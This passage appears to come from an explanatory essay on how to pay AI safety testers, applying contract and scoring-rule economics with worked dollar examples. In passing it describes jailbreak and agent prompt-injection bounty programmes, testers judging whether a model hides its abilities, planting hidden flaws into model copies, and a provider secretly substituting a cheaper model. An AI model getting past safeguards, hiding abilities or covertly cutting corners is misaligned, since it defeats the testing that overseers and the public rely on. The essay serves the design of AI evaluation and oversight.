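| 50% | Neither | No reward works | – |
| 60% | Pass | $1.25 million | $725,000 |
| 80% | Pass | $417,000 | $308,000 |

Chade and Kovrijnykh show that the client doesn't hire the expert when *γ* lies in an interval around the threshold. The client then buys or walks away without an inspection, even though one might have been very valuable.

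Outside that interval the client may hire the expert, but it asks for less effort than it would if it could observe the work. In one of their numerical examples, the threshold is 0.5. Information is most valuable when *γ* is 0.545, where an uninformed client would be indifferent between buying and not buying. This implies that a bad purchase loses 1.2 times what a good one gains. If the client could observe effort, it would choose an inspection that is right about 98 per cent of the time. Under the best available contract, it chooses one that is right about 63 per cent of the time, and its expected gain falls by about three quarters.

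### Why verified findings are different

A lazy AI tester is more likely to pass nearly every model than to flip a coin. If full effort would make the test perfect, the threshold equals *α*, the share of models that a tester passes without trying. Suppose a lazy tester passes 95 models out of 100 without regard to safety. If 80 of the models are safe, a perfect tester gives 20 warnings and the lazy tester gives 5, so the commissioning party should pay for warnings. If 99 are safe, the perfect tester gives one warning, so paying for warnings would favour the lazy tester. If 95 are safe, both testers give 5 warnings and 95 passes, so paying for either result wouldn't reward effort.

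The commissioning party can avoid this problem by checking the warnings. If it tries to reproduce every reported danger and pays only for those it confirms, the lazy tester earns nothing from false alarms. Effort then affects the payment only when the model is dangerous, so *β*ₕ is effectively zero and the threshold rises to 1. Paying for findings is then right however rare dangerous models are. Like the running example, this drops Chade and Kovrijnykh's assumption that pay cannot depend on the truth, but only for warnings, which a tester can support with evidence.

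Repeated work can also reward bad news without a separate payment. Chade and Kovrijnykh consider a client who has houses inspected one after another until buying one. Bad news extends the search and keeps the inspector employed, so a flat fee per inspection can be enough to motivate the inspector when the share of safe options is below the threshold. They note that home inspectors charge a fixed fee regardless of what they report.

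A developer could do the same by keeping one tester on each new version of a model until a version passes. In the running example, the fee would have to be at least $700,000 per version, assuming that each new version is as likely to have a flaw as the last. A tester that does the work will pass the model, and so lose the job, 84 per cent of the time, so the prospect of another round motivates it only if each round is very profitable. Paying directly for findings would cost far less.

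### How the reward grows when flaws are rare

If the flaw in the running example exists with probability *q*, careful work raises the chance of a finding by 0.7*q*. The reward for a finding therefore has to be:

reward = $100,000 / (0.7*q*)

This reward is about $714,000 when *q* is 0.2 and about $7.1 million when *q* is 0.02. The tester's rent and the expected cost of careful testing are the same in both cases, because a careful tester collects the larger reward only 1.6 per cent of the time.

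The commissioning party must still be able to pay the full $7.1 million if the tester finds something. A party with only $1 million to spend cannot induce careful work once the probability of a flaw falls below about 14 per cent, even if it would accept the average cost. Promising more than it owns doesn't help, because the tester counts only on what it expects to receive.

Spreading the payments over many tests reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A government that offered the $7.1 million reward on 50 unrelated models would pay about $5.7 million in total on average. It would still have about a 19 per cent chance of owing at least two rewards, for a total of at least $14.3 million.

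A reward of this size isn't necessarily wasteful. The same formula gives the smallest harm that makes careful testing worth its cost, because careful testing finds an additional flaw with probability 0.7*q*. So if the testing is worth doing, a commissioning party that would bear the harm from a missed flaw never has to offer more than that harm. A party without enough money can't offer the reward, and one that would bear little of the harm itself may not want to.

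With these probabilities, the formula also implies that a $50,000 reward makes it worthwhile for a tester to spend up to $7,000 on careful work if the chance of a flaw is 0.2, but only $700 if it is 0.02.

### What AI companies pay for findings

AI companies already offer bounties, which are contracts with non-negative pay. A participant who finds nothing receives nothing and owes nothing. The bounties closest to the running example are for *universal jailbreaks*, techniques that get past a model's safeguards across a wide range of questions.

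OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. It offered $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top award but cut the number of questions to five. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and raised the reward to $50,000.

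Anthropic's rewards have also risen. The company first offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as biological or chemical weapons. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* raised the limit to $25,000 for a system the company had not yet released. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions.

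The company can easily check these findings because the set of questions is fixed. It can run the submitted jailbreak and see whether the model answers. But the company also decides how much to pay. Anthropic uses an internal grading rubric and reserves the final decision, while OpenAI makes smaller awards for partial success at its own discretion. A participant who expected the company to reject half of all valid reports would have half the incentive to look for jailbreaks.

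Competition weakens the incentive further if only the first finder gets paid, as in OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 programmes. Suppose ten people attack a model with the running example's probabilities, and everyone who finds the flaw is equally likely to report it first. A $25,000 reward would support $3,500 of careful work by someone with no competitors, but only about $440 by someone whose nine competitors all work carefully. The developer may still get a good search from many people each doing a little, especially if they try different approaches, but such a reward is unlikely to fund a long investigation.

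OpenAI and Anthropic both require an application and a non-disclosure agreement for their jailbreak programmes. Anthropic gives the people it accepts free access to a version of its latest model. They may say they took part, but they need permission to publish a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. A finder therefore gets less public credit, which might otherwise have made up for a small reward.

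Other dangers are harder to reduce to a list of questions. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) started a public Safety Bug Bounty that covers, among other things, attacks in which hostile text takes control of a user's AI agent. To qualify, such an attack has to work at least half the time. For other harmful actions by agents, the tester has to show "plausible and material harm", which leaves more room for argument. The programme excludes jailbreaks. *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a short digest by Briefly, gives a maximum reward of $7,500.

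The largest bounties are for security flaws in the companies' software and systems rather than dangerous abilities in their models. OpenAI originally offered between $200 and $20,000 per flaw. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, the company had paid for 209 reports by March 2025, when it raised the maximum. It raised rewards again in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a base reward of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. Bonuses can bring the total to $172,000, more than three times the reward for a biological jailbreak.

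Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* describes the $172,000 as an example given by OpenAI, not a sum the company has paid. In another of OpenAI's examples, the reward for finding a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to about $51,600. Finders can earn a 15 per cent bonus for a reproducible demonstration. OpenAI has also added a loyalty scheme that pays larger bonuses to participants in higher tiers. The scheme resembles the contracts in Chade and Kovrijnykh's repeated model, where bad news raises the expert's expected future pay.

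Anthropic's security bounty requires each report to include a working demonstration of the flaw. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it pays only once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. It can also close unproven reports written by an AI. Checking reports costs the company money even when it pays no reward. Clubic reports that the open-source project curl ended its bounty programme in January 2026 after a surge of unreliable reports.

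None of these programmes pays for a pass. If nobody claims a bounty, the model may have no such flaw, or nobody may have thought the reward justified a serious search. A developer that wants evidence that a model is safe therefore also needs to know how much work people did.

### Developers who adapt to the tester

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, object to bounties for a different reason. A developer may build more carefully when it sees that its tester is good. A good tester then has few dangers to find, so it earns few bounties and has no reason to remain good.

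Their model concerns *regulatory markets*, a proposal by Clark and Hadfield in which the government sets safety targets and AI developers must hire private regulators to show that they meet the targets. These regulators do the tester's job. Each one first chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. A high-quality regulator earns 1 unit less before any government payment, but detects an unsafe developer with probability 0.6. A low-quality regulator detects nothing. Developers can see a regulator's quality, but the government can't.

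Each developer either always builds safely, never builds safely, or builds safely only if it faces a high-quality tester. Skipping safety work speeds up development but risks a disaster. A tester that catches an unsafe developer slows it to half the speed of a safe one. The model focuses on what Bova and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where society would prefer safe development but developers left to themselves would choose unsafe development.

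The government can offer a payment of 1.2 units per developer in one of two ways. Under "bounty incentives", the tester gets the payment only if it catches an unsafe developer. Under "vigilant incentives", the tester always gets the payment unless it fails to detect unsafe behaviour. Vigilant incentives therefore work like the fee that a tester forfeits after a miss. The tester's profits are:

| Developers' behaviour | Bounty: high-quality | Bounty: low-quality | Vigilant: high-quality | Vigilant: low-quality |
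|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality tester | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row contains their main argument. Under a bounty, a high-quality tester spends 1 unit and catches nobody, because its presence has already made the developers behave. It would be better off becoming low-quality, and a larger bounty would not change that because there would still be nobody to catch. Under vigilant incentives, a tester keeps its payment if it is high-quality and loses it if it is low-quality.

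In general, a vigilant payment *g* makes high quality worthwhile against developers who adapt if:

*g* > (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ) / (1 − *p*ₗ²)

Here *r*ₗ − *r*ₕ is the profit a tester gives up by being high-quality, and *p*ₗ is the chance that a low-quality tester detects an unsafe developer. The square appears because two developers compete and the tester must catch both to keep its payment. With the numbers above, *g* must exceed 1.

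Bova and colleagues then simulate 50 testers and 50 developers who tend to copy more successful members of their own group and occasionally try something new. Under bounties, testers end up low-quality and developers behave as if there were no testers. Under vigilant incentives, many testers in the dilemma zone become high-quality and unsafe development becomes less common.

But it doesn't disappear. Developers sometimes drift into building safely regardless of who tests them. Low-quality testers then keep their payments too, so testers stop investing, and unsafe development can return. A payment of 1.2 also isn't enough to sustain good testing while developers ignore it, as the middle row of the table shows. That would take a payment above about 2.8. But a payment that high would also keep testers policing developers when the risk is low and society would gain more from speed, which Bova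 and colleagues call overregulation. They find that this matters less when an AI disaster would greatly harm people outside the industry.

The simulated comparison puts bounties at some disadvantage because it sets the bounty too low. If developers never build safely, a tester would expect to earn only 0.72 from a bounty of 1.2, which doesn't cover the extra cost of high-quality testing. A bounty above about 1.67 would cover it. The theoretical objection to bounties still holds with a larger bounty, but only if developers adapt almost completely.

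The running example can show how much the developer would have to adapt. Suppose the chance of a flaw is still 0.2 if the tester shirks, but falls if the developer sees that the tester is careful. Everything else stays the same, and every missed flaw is eventually discovered.

| Chance of a flaw under a careful tester | Reward needed for a finding | Expected pay with the reward | Expected pay with a forfeitable fee |
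|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no adaptation) | $714,000 | $114,000 | $686,000 |
| 10% | $1.67 million | $133,000 | $613,000 |
| 5% | $5 million | $200,000 | $582,000 |
| 3% | $25 million | $600,000 | $571,000 |
| 2% | No reward works | – | $566,000 |

If careful testing halves the chance of a flaw, rewarding findings costs less than a quarter as much as the forfeitable fee. The fee becomes cheaper only when the developer's adaptation cuts the chance of a flaw to about 3 per cent. At 2 per cent, a careful tester makes a finding 1.6 per cent of the time and a shirker 2 per cent, because the shirker faces a more careless developer. A reward for findings would then encourage shirking. The commissioning party may run out of money well before that point, because the reward reaches $5 million when the chance of a flaw is still 5 per cent.

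The forfeitable fee can be worth its high price when developers adapt this much. In the last row, the commissioning party pays about $566,000 on average, and the chance of a miss falls from 18 per cent to 0.4 per cent. If that party bears the harm itself, the fee is worth paying when a miss would cause more than about $3.2 million in harm. Most of the improvement comes from the developer's extra care, so judging the tester only by its number of findings would undervalue it.

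Developers can adapt only if they learn how good the tester is while they can still change the model. That is plausible for testers who work inside the company for months or return for each new model, but less so for a tester that arrives a few days before release, as SecureBio did with OpenAI's Astra. The objection is also weaker for the companies' own bounty programmes, in which the developer pays to learn about flaws it wants to fix. It is strongest when a government pays the tester and the developer would rather avoid the cost of safety work.

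Bova and colleagues also worry that bounties would turn testers into adversaries of the developers' own safety staff, and could tempt testers to exaggerate dangers. Vigilant incentives don't reward a finding more than a correct pass, so they fit better with the AI Evaluator Forum's demand that pay not depend on findings. But private firms may not want a business in which one miss could cost them most of their income. The government would also need enough expertise and access to discover misses itself, because a tester keeps the whole fee if its misses stay hidden.

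## How can a tester be paid when its report could be false or the truth never emerges?

A developer can check a reported jailbreak by running it, but many conclusions are harder to check. A tester might read a thousand transcripts and conclude that there is a 30 per cent chance the model is hiding some of its abilities. No single prompt would confirm this, and a tester that had read nothing could report the same number. The contract therefore has to get the tester both to do the work and to report honestly what it believes.

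Paying a tester for warnings, or for passes, would lead it to report that result whatever it found. To avoid this, the commissioning party has to compare the report with something the tester doesn't control, most obviously the truth, if it ever emerges.

### Paying for accurate probabilities

A *scoring rule* is a payment formula that depends on the probability the tester reports and on what turns out to be true. The rule is *proper* if the tester expects to earn the most by reporting the probability it really believes. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, use the quadratic rule as an example:

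payment = 100 × [1 − (*r* − *x*)²]

Here *r* is the reported probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Their event is a project's success, but it could also be a model proving dangerous. A tester that believes danger is 75 per cent likely and says so receives 93.75 if the model is dangerous and 43.75 if it is safe, or 81.25 on average. If it plays the danger down to 50 per cent, it receives 75 either way. If it exaggerates to 100 per cent, it receives 100 if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is safe, which is also 75 on average.

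Under a proper rule, the tester earns the most on average by reporting honestly, but the rule may not pay enough to make it investigate. Suppose the tester in the running example can no longer prove that a flaw exists, but the truth always emerges later. A quadratic rule that makes careful work worthwhile needs a maximum payment of about $919,000 and costs about $884,000 on average. It is expensive because a tester that never looks at the model and reports the 20 per cent probability everyone started with would still collect 84 per cent of the maximum on average.

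Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, find the cheapest payment rule when pay can't be negative. It amounts to letting the tester choose from a menu of bets, one for each possible truth. Each bet pays only if it is right, and a tester that hasn't run the test expects the same amount from every bet. In the running example, a flaw is a quarter as likely as no flaw, so a correct bet on a flaw pays four times as much as a correct bet against one.

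In their model, a tester that doesn't pay for information learns nothing. The bets would then pay $625,000 for correctly reporting a flaw and $156,250 for a correct pass, and a careful tester would earn $225,000 on average. In the running example, the desk check catches a tenth of flaws, which makes shirking more attractive. The payments therefore rise to about $714,000 and $161,000, and a careful tester's average earnings rise to about $243,000.

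That is more than twice the $114,000 that careful work costs when the tester can prove its findings. The difference pays for correct passes. Without that payment, a tester could claim a flaw in every model, be right a fifth of the time, and earn about $143,000 per model without doing any work.

Papireddygari and Waggoner put no upper limit on payments, so in their model the ban on fines makes information more expensive but doesn't limit how much the commissioning party can buy. If the commissioning party has a budget, the ban does limit effort. Careful work raises the chance of a correct warning by 0.14, so a party that can pay at most $500,000 can't induce work that costs the tester more than $70,000. If it could also fine the tester about $214,000 for a miss, it could induce the full $100,000 of work with the same $500,000.

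### What fines can achieve

In the models so far, the tester could only work or shirk. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Buying Opinions*, let the agent choose what to investigate and how thoroughly. The principal can't observe how the agent investigates or what it discovers, but can base pay on both the report and the truth. They show that the principal can get the agent to investigate exactly as the principal wishes and report honestly. If the agent is risk-neutral and the contract can include fines, this costs no more than if the principal could watch the agent.

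For each possible truth, the investigation the principal wants determines how much more the principal must pay for an accurate report than for an inaccurate one. The principal can then add or subtract a fixed amount for each truth, whatever the agent reported. Since the agent can't influence the truth, these amounts don't affect its incentives, and the principal can lower them until the agent just breaks even.

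The agent might also investigate, dislike what it sees, and leave without reporting. In the standard moral hazard problem, this option is as harmful as a ban on fines, because an agent that has seen its own poor output knows a penalty is coming and leaves first. But a tester that has just formed an opinion doesn't yet know whether that opinion is wrong, so the contract can still hold it to an uncertain penalty.

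Whitmeyer and Zhang give a numerical example whose amounts can be read as millions of dollars. A model has a 60 per cent probability of being dangerous. The commissioning party wants the tester to investigate until it believes that probability is either 25 or 75 per cent. The investigation costs $105,000 on average, and the tester could earn $650,000 elsewhere, so the lowest possible price is $755,000. The first contract below is theirs, and the other two follow from their conditions.

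| Report and truth | Ignores early exit | Allows for exit, with fines | Allows for exit, no fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "25% likely", no danger | $1,012,500 | $1,245,000 | $1,050,600 |
| "25% likely", danger | $0 | −$155,000 | $0 |
| "75% likely", no danger | $12,500 | $245,000 | $50,600 |
| "75% likely", danger | $1,000,000 | $845,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected pay | $755,000 | $755,000 | $770,300 |

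Under the first contract, the tester earns about $12,000 more by investigating superficially than by doing what the commissioning party wants. It spends about $26,000 on average and ends up believing that the danger is either 52 or 77 per cent likely. It reports if the figure is 77 and leaves for the other job if it is 52.

The second contract adds $232,500 to every payment if there is no danger and subtracts $155,000 if there is. The average payment and the reward for accuracy don't change. But the tester now expects higher pay after seeing evidence that the model is safe, which is when it would leave under the first contract. The commissioning party couldn't do this by selling the project to the tester, because that contract ties pay to the project's value and leaves only the overall price to adjust.

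The repair requires a fine of $155,000 for a tester that reports 25 per cent when the danger is real. Without fines, the cheapest contract costs about $15,000 more. The difference is that small only because the tester has to earn $650,000 to accept the job. If it had no other work, careful investigation would cost $105,000 with fines and $750,000 without them. If its other work were worth at least $805,000, banning fines would cost nothing, because even the lowest payment in the efficient contract would be positive. More generally, Whitmeyer and Zhang find that the ban does no harm if the agent has good enough alternatives, can learn cheaply enough, or isn't asked to learn too much.

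### Risk-averse testers

A tester that dislikes risk may not report honestly under the quadratic rule. In Liu and Saona's example, a sufficiently cautious analyst prefers a guaranteed payment of 75 to a gamble between 93.75 and 43.75, so it reports 50 per cent instead of the 75 per cent it believes. If the commissioning party knows exactly how risk-averse the tester is, it can correct for this by choosing payments so that the tester's utilities, rather than the dollar amounts, form a proper scoring rule.

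Liu and Saona then look for the rule that gives the strongest incentive to investigate when pay must stay between a floor and a ceiling. For a yes-or-no question, the best rule again offers only two bets, one for every report above the initial probability and one for every report below it. The payments depend on the initial probability and the tester's risk aversion, but not on how informative the test is.

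Risk aversion doesn't always weaken the incentive to test. Suppose a danger has a 50 per cent chance of being real, a test would move the tester's estimate to 25 or 75 per cent, and the commissioning party pays $1 million if the tester's judgement about the danger proves right. A risk-neutral tester would spend up to $250,000 on the test. A moderately risk-averse one would spend up to $263,000, because the test makes its income more certain as well as higher on average. But a tester about fourteen times as risk-averse as the moderate one would spend only about $69,000. A tester so risk-averse that it cares only about the worst case would spend nothing, because it could receive no payment with or without the test.

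The commissioning party is unlikely to know a tester's attitude to risk so precisely. Liu and Saona show that, apart from payments that ignore the report, only one crude kind of rule makes honesty the best policy for every degree of risk aversion. The tester says which outcome is more likely, and is paid one amount if that outcome occurs and a lower amount if it doesn't. This is of little use for rare dangers, because a tester that thinks a danger is 30 per cent likely and one that thinks it is 2 per cent likely would both say "probably safe". Liu and Saona note that contracts can recover exact probabilities by using lotteries, in which the report affects the chance of winning a fixed prize.

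### When the truth stays hidden

All of these contracts depend on finding out whether the report was true, but if the developer withholds a model because the tester called it dangerous, nobody may ever learn whether the tester was right. The contract then has to pay the same for true and false warnings. In the running example this payment must still be about $714,000, because the tester wouldn't search for less. But a tester could now collect it every time by issuing a warning without searching, so the payment for a correct pass must be even higher, about $875,000.

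| What the commissioning party can learn | Expected pay for careful work |
|---|---|
| The tester can prove its findings | $114,000 |
| The tester can't prove them, but the truth always emerges | $243,000 |
| The tester can't prove them, and the truth emerges only after release | $814,000 |

Even a released model may hide its flaw for years. Return to the tester that can prove its findings and forfeits its fee after a miss. Careful work lowers the chance of a miss by 0.14. If only one miss in ten comes to light, careful work lowers the chance of losing the fee by only 0.014, so the fee at stake has to rise from about $714,000 to about $7.1 million. In general, if a share *d* of misses comes to light:

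fee at stake = $100,000 / (0.14 × *d*)

A careful tester would keep the $7.1 million fee 99.6 per cent of the time, so the commissioning party would pay nearly all of it on average. With fines, hidden misses needn't raise the average cost. The commissioning party could pay about $129,000 for each job and fine the tester about $7 million whenever a miss came to light. Careful work would still cost the commissioning party $100,000 on average, but the tester would need $7 million to cover the fine. A reward for verified findings avoids the problem, because it doesn't depend on anyone discovering misses.

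If the commissioning party has no information except the tester's report, Whitmeyer and Zhang call the situation "hopeless", because pay can't depend on whether the report is accurate or invented. Sometimes pay can depend on the commissioning party's own decision instead. Baseball scouts earn a bonus if a player they recommended makes the team, and recruiters earn a fee if the firm hires their candidate. This works because the team or firm also makes its own assessment of the player or candidate.

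A developer could similarly pay a bonus whenever it delays a release because of the tester's report, but it could then avoid paying by going ahead with the release. Whitmeyer and Zhang warn that such contracts can distort the principal's decision and leave the agent with more rent, and that they can't induce every kind of investigation. The bonus would also reward a convincing false alarm that the developer's own examination fails to expose.

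### Re-testing a random sample

If the truth won't emerge on its own, the commissioning party can pay a second team to re-test some of the models that the first team passed. The organisers of a pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat, India, did something similar when they sent people to back-check auditors' readings. Suppose the second team works carefully, costs $100,000 per model, and finds 80 per cent of the flaws the first team missed. If the second team re-tests every model the first team passed, the forfeitable fee has to be about $893,000. On average, the commissioning party then pays the first team about $864,000 and spends another $84,000 on re-tests.

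Re-testing one pass in ten saves most of the $84,000, but it makes a missed flaw ten times less likely to be discovered. If the tester keeps its fee on every model that nobody re-tests, the fee has to rise to $8.9 million. The commissioning party can avoid most of this cost by selecting one job in ten at random and paying only for those. The tester then receives $8.9 million for each selected job unless the second team finds a flaw that the tester missed. The tester's average pay per job is again $864,000, and re-tests cost $8,400 per job.

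The same trick works with one job in a hundred, or one in a million. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, prove a general version for users who pay AI providers by results. The user can push the cost of inspection towards zero by inspecting less and less often and paying more after each inspection. Saig and colleagues consider such contracts unrealistic because the payments would eventually exceed any budget and would deter even a slightly risk-averse provider.

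They consider two restrictions that rule these contracts out. The first is that the user can't commit to how often it will inspect, and the second is that the payment after an inspection can't exceed the payment without one. Random inspection can still save money under either restriction. But in the re-testing example, the second restriction would require the commissioning party to pay the $8.9 million on every job it doesn't re-test.

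Re-tests can't catch a flaw that both teams overlook. The 80 per cent figure is probably optimistic, since flaws that survive a careful first test are likely to be hard to find. The second team also needs a reason to work. If the commissioning party pays it for findings, the reward has to be about $3 million, because a careful first team leaves a flaw in fewer than 5 per cent of the models it passes.

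### Cases with known answers

In laboratory proficiency testing, an organiser sends laboratories samples whose contents it knows and checks whether their results are correct. The equivalent for AI would be to train a hidden flaw into a copy of a model and see whether the tester finds it.

Suppose a tester examines ten models without knowing which one contains a planted flaw. The commissioning party pays about $1.43 million if the tester finds it. Careful work on all ten models costs $1 million and raises the chance of this payment from 10 to 80 per cent, so it is just worthwhile for the tester. The commissioning party's average cost is about $114,000 per model, plus the cost of planting the flaw. This is the same as paying for real findings, but it works even if the other nine models have no flaw or nobody ever discovers the flaws the tester missed.

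The method fails if the tester recognises the altered model. The tester could then work carefully on that model alone and expect a profit of about $1.04 million, instead of about $143,000 for working on all ten. Hiding which model is altered would be difficult with advanced AI, because developers release few models and a tester inside the company may know which one is due for release. A developer that hires the tester also has a motive to tell it which model is altered, since a tester that does well on planted cases makes the developer's passes look more credible.

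Planted cases also can't test whether a tester would find a danger that nobody has thought of. A tester could become very good at finding the kinds of flaw that organisers know how to plant, and neglect everything else.

### Comparing independent testers

The commissioning party could instead give the same model to two testers that don't communicate. Paying them only for agreeing would reward laziness, because two testers that pass every model without testing it always agree, while two careful testers with independent chances of missing a flaw agree only about 94 per cent of the time.

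A better contract makes a tester forfeit its fee when the other tester proves a flaw it missed. If the other tester is careful, a fee of about $893,000 is enough to make careful work worthwhile. But if the other tester does only the desk check, careful work raises the first tester's expected pay by only $12,500, far less than its cost. So if both testers do only the desk check, neither has a reason to change, even if they never discuss it.

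Comparing two testers' reports can't reveal a flaw that both missed. If both testers rely on the same published questions, or hand their analysis to the same AI model, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the second test will add less confidence than it seems to. Testers that communicate could also agree to hide each other's misses.

### Inspecting only after certain results

Closer inspection costs money, so the commissioning party may want to reserve it for when the first result is inconclusive. Saig and colleagues study this by letting a user see a cheap, rough signal of quality before deciding whether to pay for a better one. As in the work of Velasevic and colleagues, the provider might secretly use a cheaper AI model. Payments to the provider can't be negative.

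Their first application used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts on which evaluators compare models' answers with those of a reference model. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The rough signal was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters, and the inspection was a human comparison with the reference answer. The best contract pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspection. A short answer is inspected, and the contract pays $0.47 if it beats the reference.

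This contract makes the provider use GPT-4o and gives the user an expected gain of $1.00 per answer, 14 per cent more than the best contract without this flexibility. Saig and colleagues calculated these results from benchmark data, assuming that an answer better than the reference is worth $2 to the user. They did not test the contracts on real providers.

In a second application, the provider repairs software and the user runs a few tests before deciding whether to run more. Under the best contract, if further tests are cheap, the user runs them when the code passes all the initial ones. If they are more expensive, the user runs them only when the code fails all the initial ones, and if they are more expensive still, the user doesn't run them at all. With the paper's data, the best design had 3 initial tests and 17 further ones.

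Inspecting work isn't always worth the cost, even when the work itself is. Saig and colleagues give an example in which good work costs 1 and is worth 2, but the user can recognise it only by paying another 1 for an inspection, which uses up the entire gain. The same could happen in AI testing if checking an expert's judgment takes as much skilled labour as forming it.

A commissioning party could use the number of transcripts a tester opened as its rough signal and ask experts to review the tester's reasoning when that number is low. This wouldn't catch a tester that opened every transcript without reading any of them carefully. Selective inspection misses any poor work whose rough signal doesn't trigger an inspection, so payment in those cases has to stay low, as it does for long answers in the first application.

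### Committing to checks in advance

A threat to check a tester's report works only if the tester believes it. Once a tester has passed a model, the model seems less likely to be dangerous, and the commissioning party has less reason to pay for a second look. A tester that expects this will work less. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares two responses to this problem in financial auditing.

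Under the first, someone representing investors commits to a level of checking before the auditor starts work. Gao and colleagues associate this with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US listed companies. Under the second, the checker waits for the auditor's report and then decides how much to check, using private information about whether the report is wrong. Gao and colleagues associate this with peer review, in which auditors use their expertise to judge each other's work.

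In their model, half of all projects are bad. An auditor fails if it approves a bad one, and suffers a loss if caught. With both of the model's incentive parameters set to one half, a checker that decides later and has no private information would uncover 24 per cent of the auditor's failures, compared with 29 per cent for one that commits in advance. The auditor also works harder under commitment, and the chance that neither detects a bad project falls from about 36 to 33 per cent.

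Private information can outweigh this advantage. Suppose the later checker sometimes learns for certain whether the project is bad. With the same parameters, it prefers to decide later if it learns this more than about 3 per cent of the time, because it can then avoid paying to check good projects. But deciding later lets fewer bad projects through only if it learns this more than about 20 per cent of the time.

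Gao and colleagues find that committing to checks becomes more attractive when checking is expensive or the auditor has more to lose. A tester with few assets has little to lose beyond its fee, so commitment helps less with such a tester. Neither arrangement catches a danger that the checker can't recognise, a case the model excludes by assuming that checks are never wrong.

Between 3 and 20 per cent, deciding later saves the checker money but lets more bad projects through. This is a reasonable trade-off in the model because the checker represents the investors who bear the losses. A developer checking its own tester would keep the savings while the public bore part of the harm, so it could prefer to decide later even when committing in advance would protect the public better.

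## Does it matter who hires and pays the tester?

Whoever hires a tester decides how much work to pay for and how closely to check it, and a developer may want less of both than the public would. Credit ratings raise the same problem. Investors rely on a rating agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay, but the borrower usually pays for the rating. After the 2008 financial crisis, a US Senate inquiry traced inaccurate ratings partly to inadequate staffing, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed letting borrowers pay for them.

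In *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013) connect the two explanations. They ask how hard a rating agency will work when nobody can see its effort, and how that depends on who orders the rating.

### Three possible payers

In their model, a firm needs money for a project that is either good or bad, and nobody, including the firm, knows which. The agency's rating is right with probability 1/2 + *e*, where *e* is its hidden effort. Investors see the rating and decide whether to fund the project. The agency's fees can depend on the rating and on whether a funded project succeeds, but they can't be negative. In AI testing, the agency corresponds to the tester, the firm to the developer, and funding the project to releasing the model.

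As in Chade and Kovrijnykh's model, the best contract pays for only one of the two ratings, and the share of good projects determines which. In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, though, a high rating earns a fee only if the project then succeeds. If the agency can lie about what it found, the contract must include fees for both ratings. They argue that future business can replace these conditional fees, because an agency whose ratings prove accurate can charge more later.

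Fees that make the agency work harder also leave it more profit. A *social planner*, who wants the largest total gain regardless of who receives it, would therefore let the agency keep the whole gain from the project. Even this doesn't achieve the first-best effort, because the fees needed for that would leave the firm with a loss.

A firm that orders its own rating won't give up as much profit. If the average project is worth funding, the firm could borrow without a rating, so it orders one only if it keeps at least as much profit as it would have made without one. This limits the agency's fees and therefore its effort.

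In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's numerical example, a successful project returns $1.80 for every dollar invested. Good projects succeed 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 30 per cent. The table applies their equations to a $1 million project when half of all projects are good.

| Who orders the rating | Chance the rating is right | Agency's profit | Firm's profit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
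| Planner | 79% | $188,000 | $0 | $188,000 |
| Investors | 76% | $122,000 | $50,000 | $172,000 |
| Firm, one agency | 72% | $76,000 | $80,000 | $156,000 |
| Firm, competing agencies | 66% | $26,000 | $98,000 | $124,000 |
| Nobody | – | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |

If the planner could observe effort, the rating would be right 95 per cent of the time and the total gain would be $222,000.

It no longer matters who pays if the average project isn't worth funding, which in this example means fewer than about 43 per cent of projects are good. The firm then gets nothing without a rating, so it is willing to pay as much as the planner would.

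A developer that can release its model without an outside test resembles a firm that can borrow without a rating. A law that required a pass before release would remove that option, so the developer would be willing to pay more for a test. But the law would also make a pass valuable to the developer even if the tester did little work. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite a model by Opp and colleagues in which agencies give more high ratings when regulators rely on ratings, and the ratings can become more or less informative.

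### Why investors can be worse payers

Investors buy more accurate ratings than the firm does because they don't care about the firm's profit. They can pass the cost of the rating on to the firm through the interest rate, up to the rate it would pay without a rating. The firm pays that same rate but gets the loan only after a high rating, so it keeps less profit and the agency can earn more.

However, investors order ratings even when the information isn't worth its cost. If none of them did, one investor could quietly buy a cheap rating, lend only after a high one, and do better than investors who lend to everybody. So there is no stable outcome in which investors fund projects without ratings. If 80 per cent of projects are good in the example, the planner and the firm would both skip the rating, for a total gain of $404,000. Investors would still order one, at a cost of about $4,000, and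 then lend even when the rating was low.

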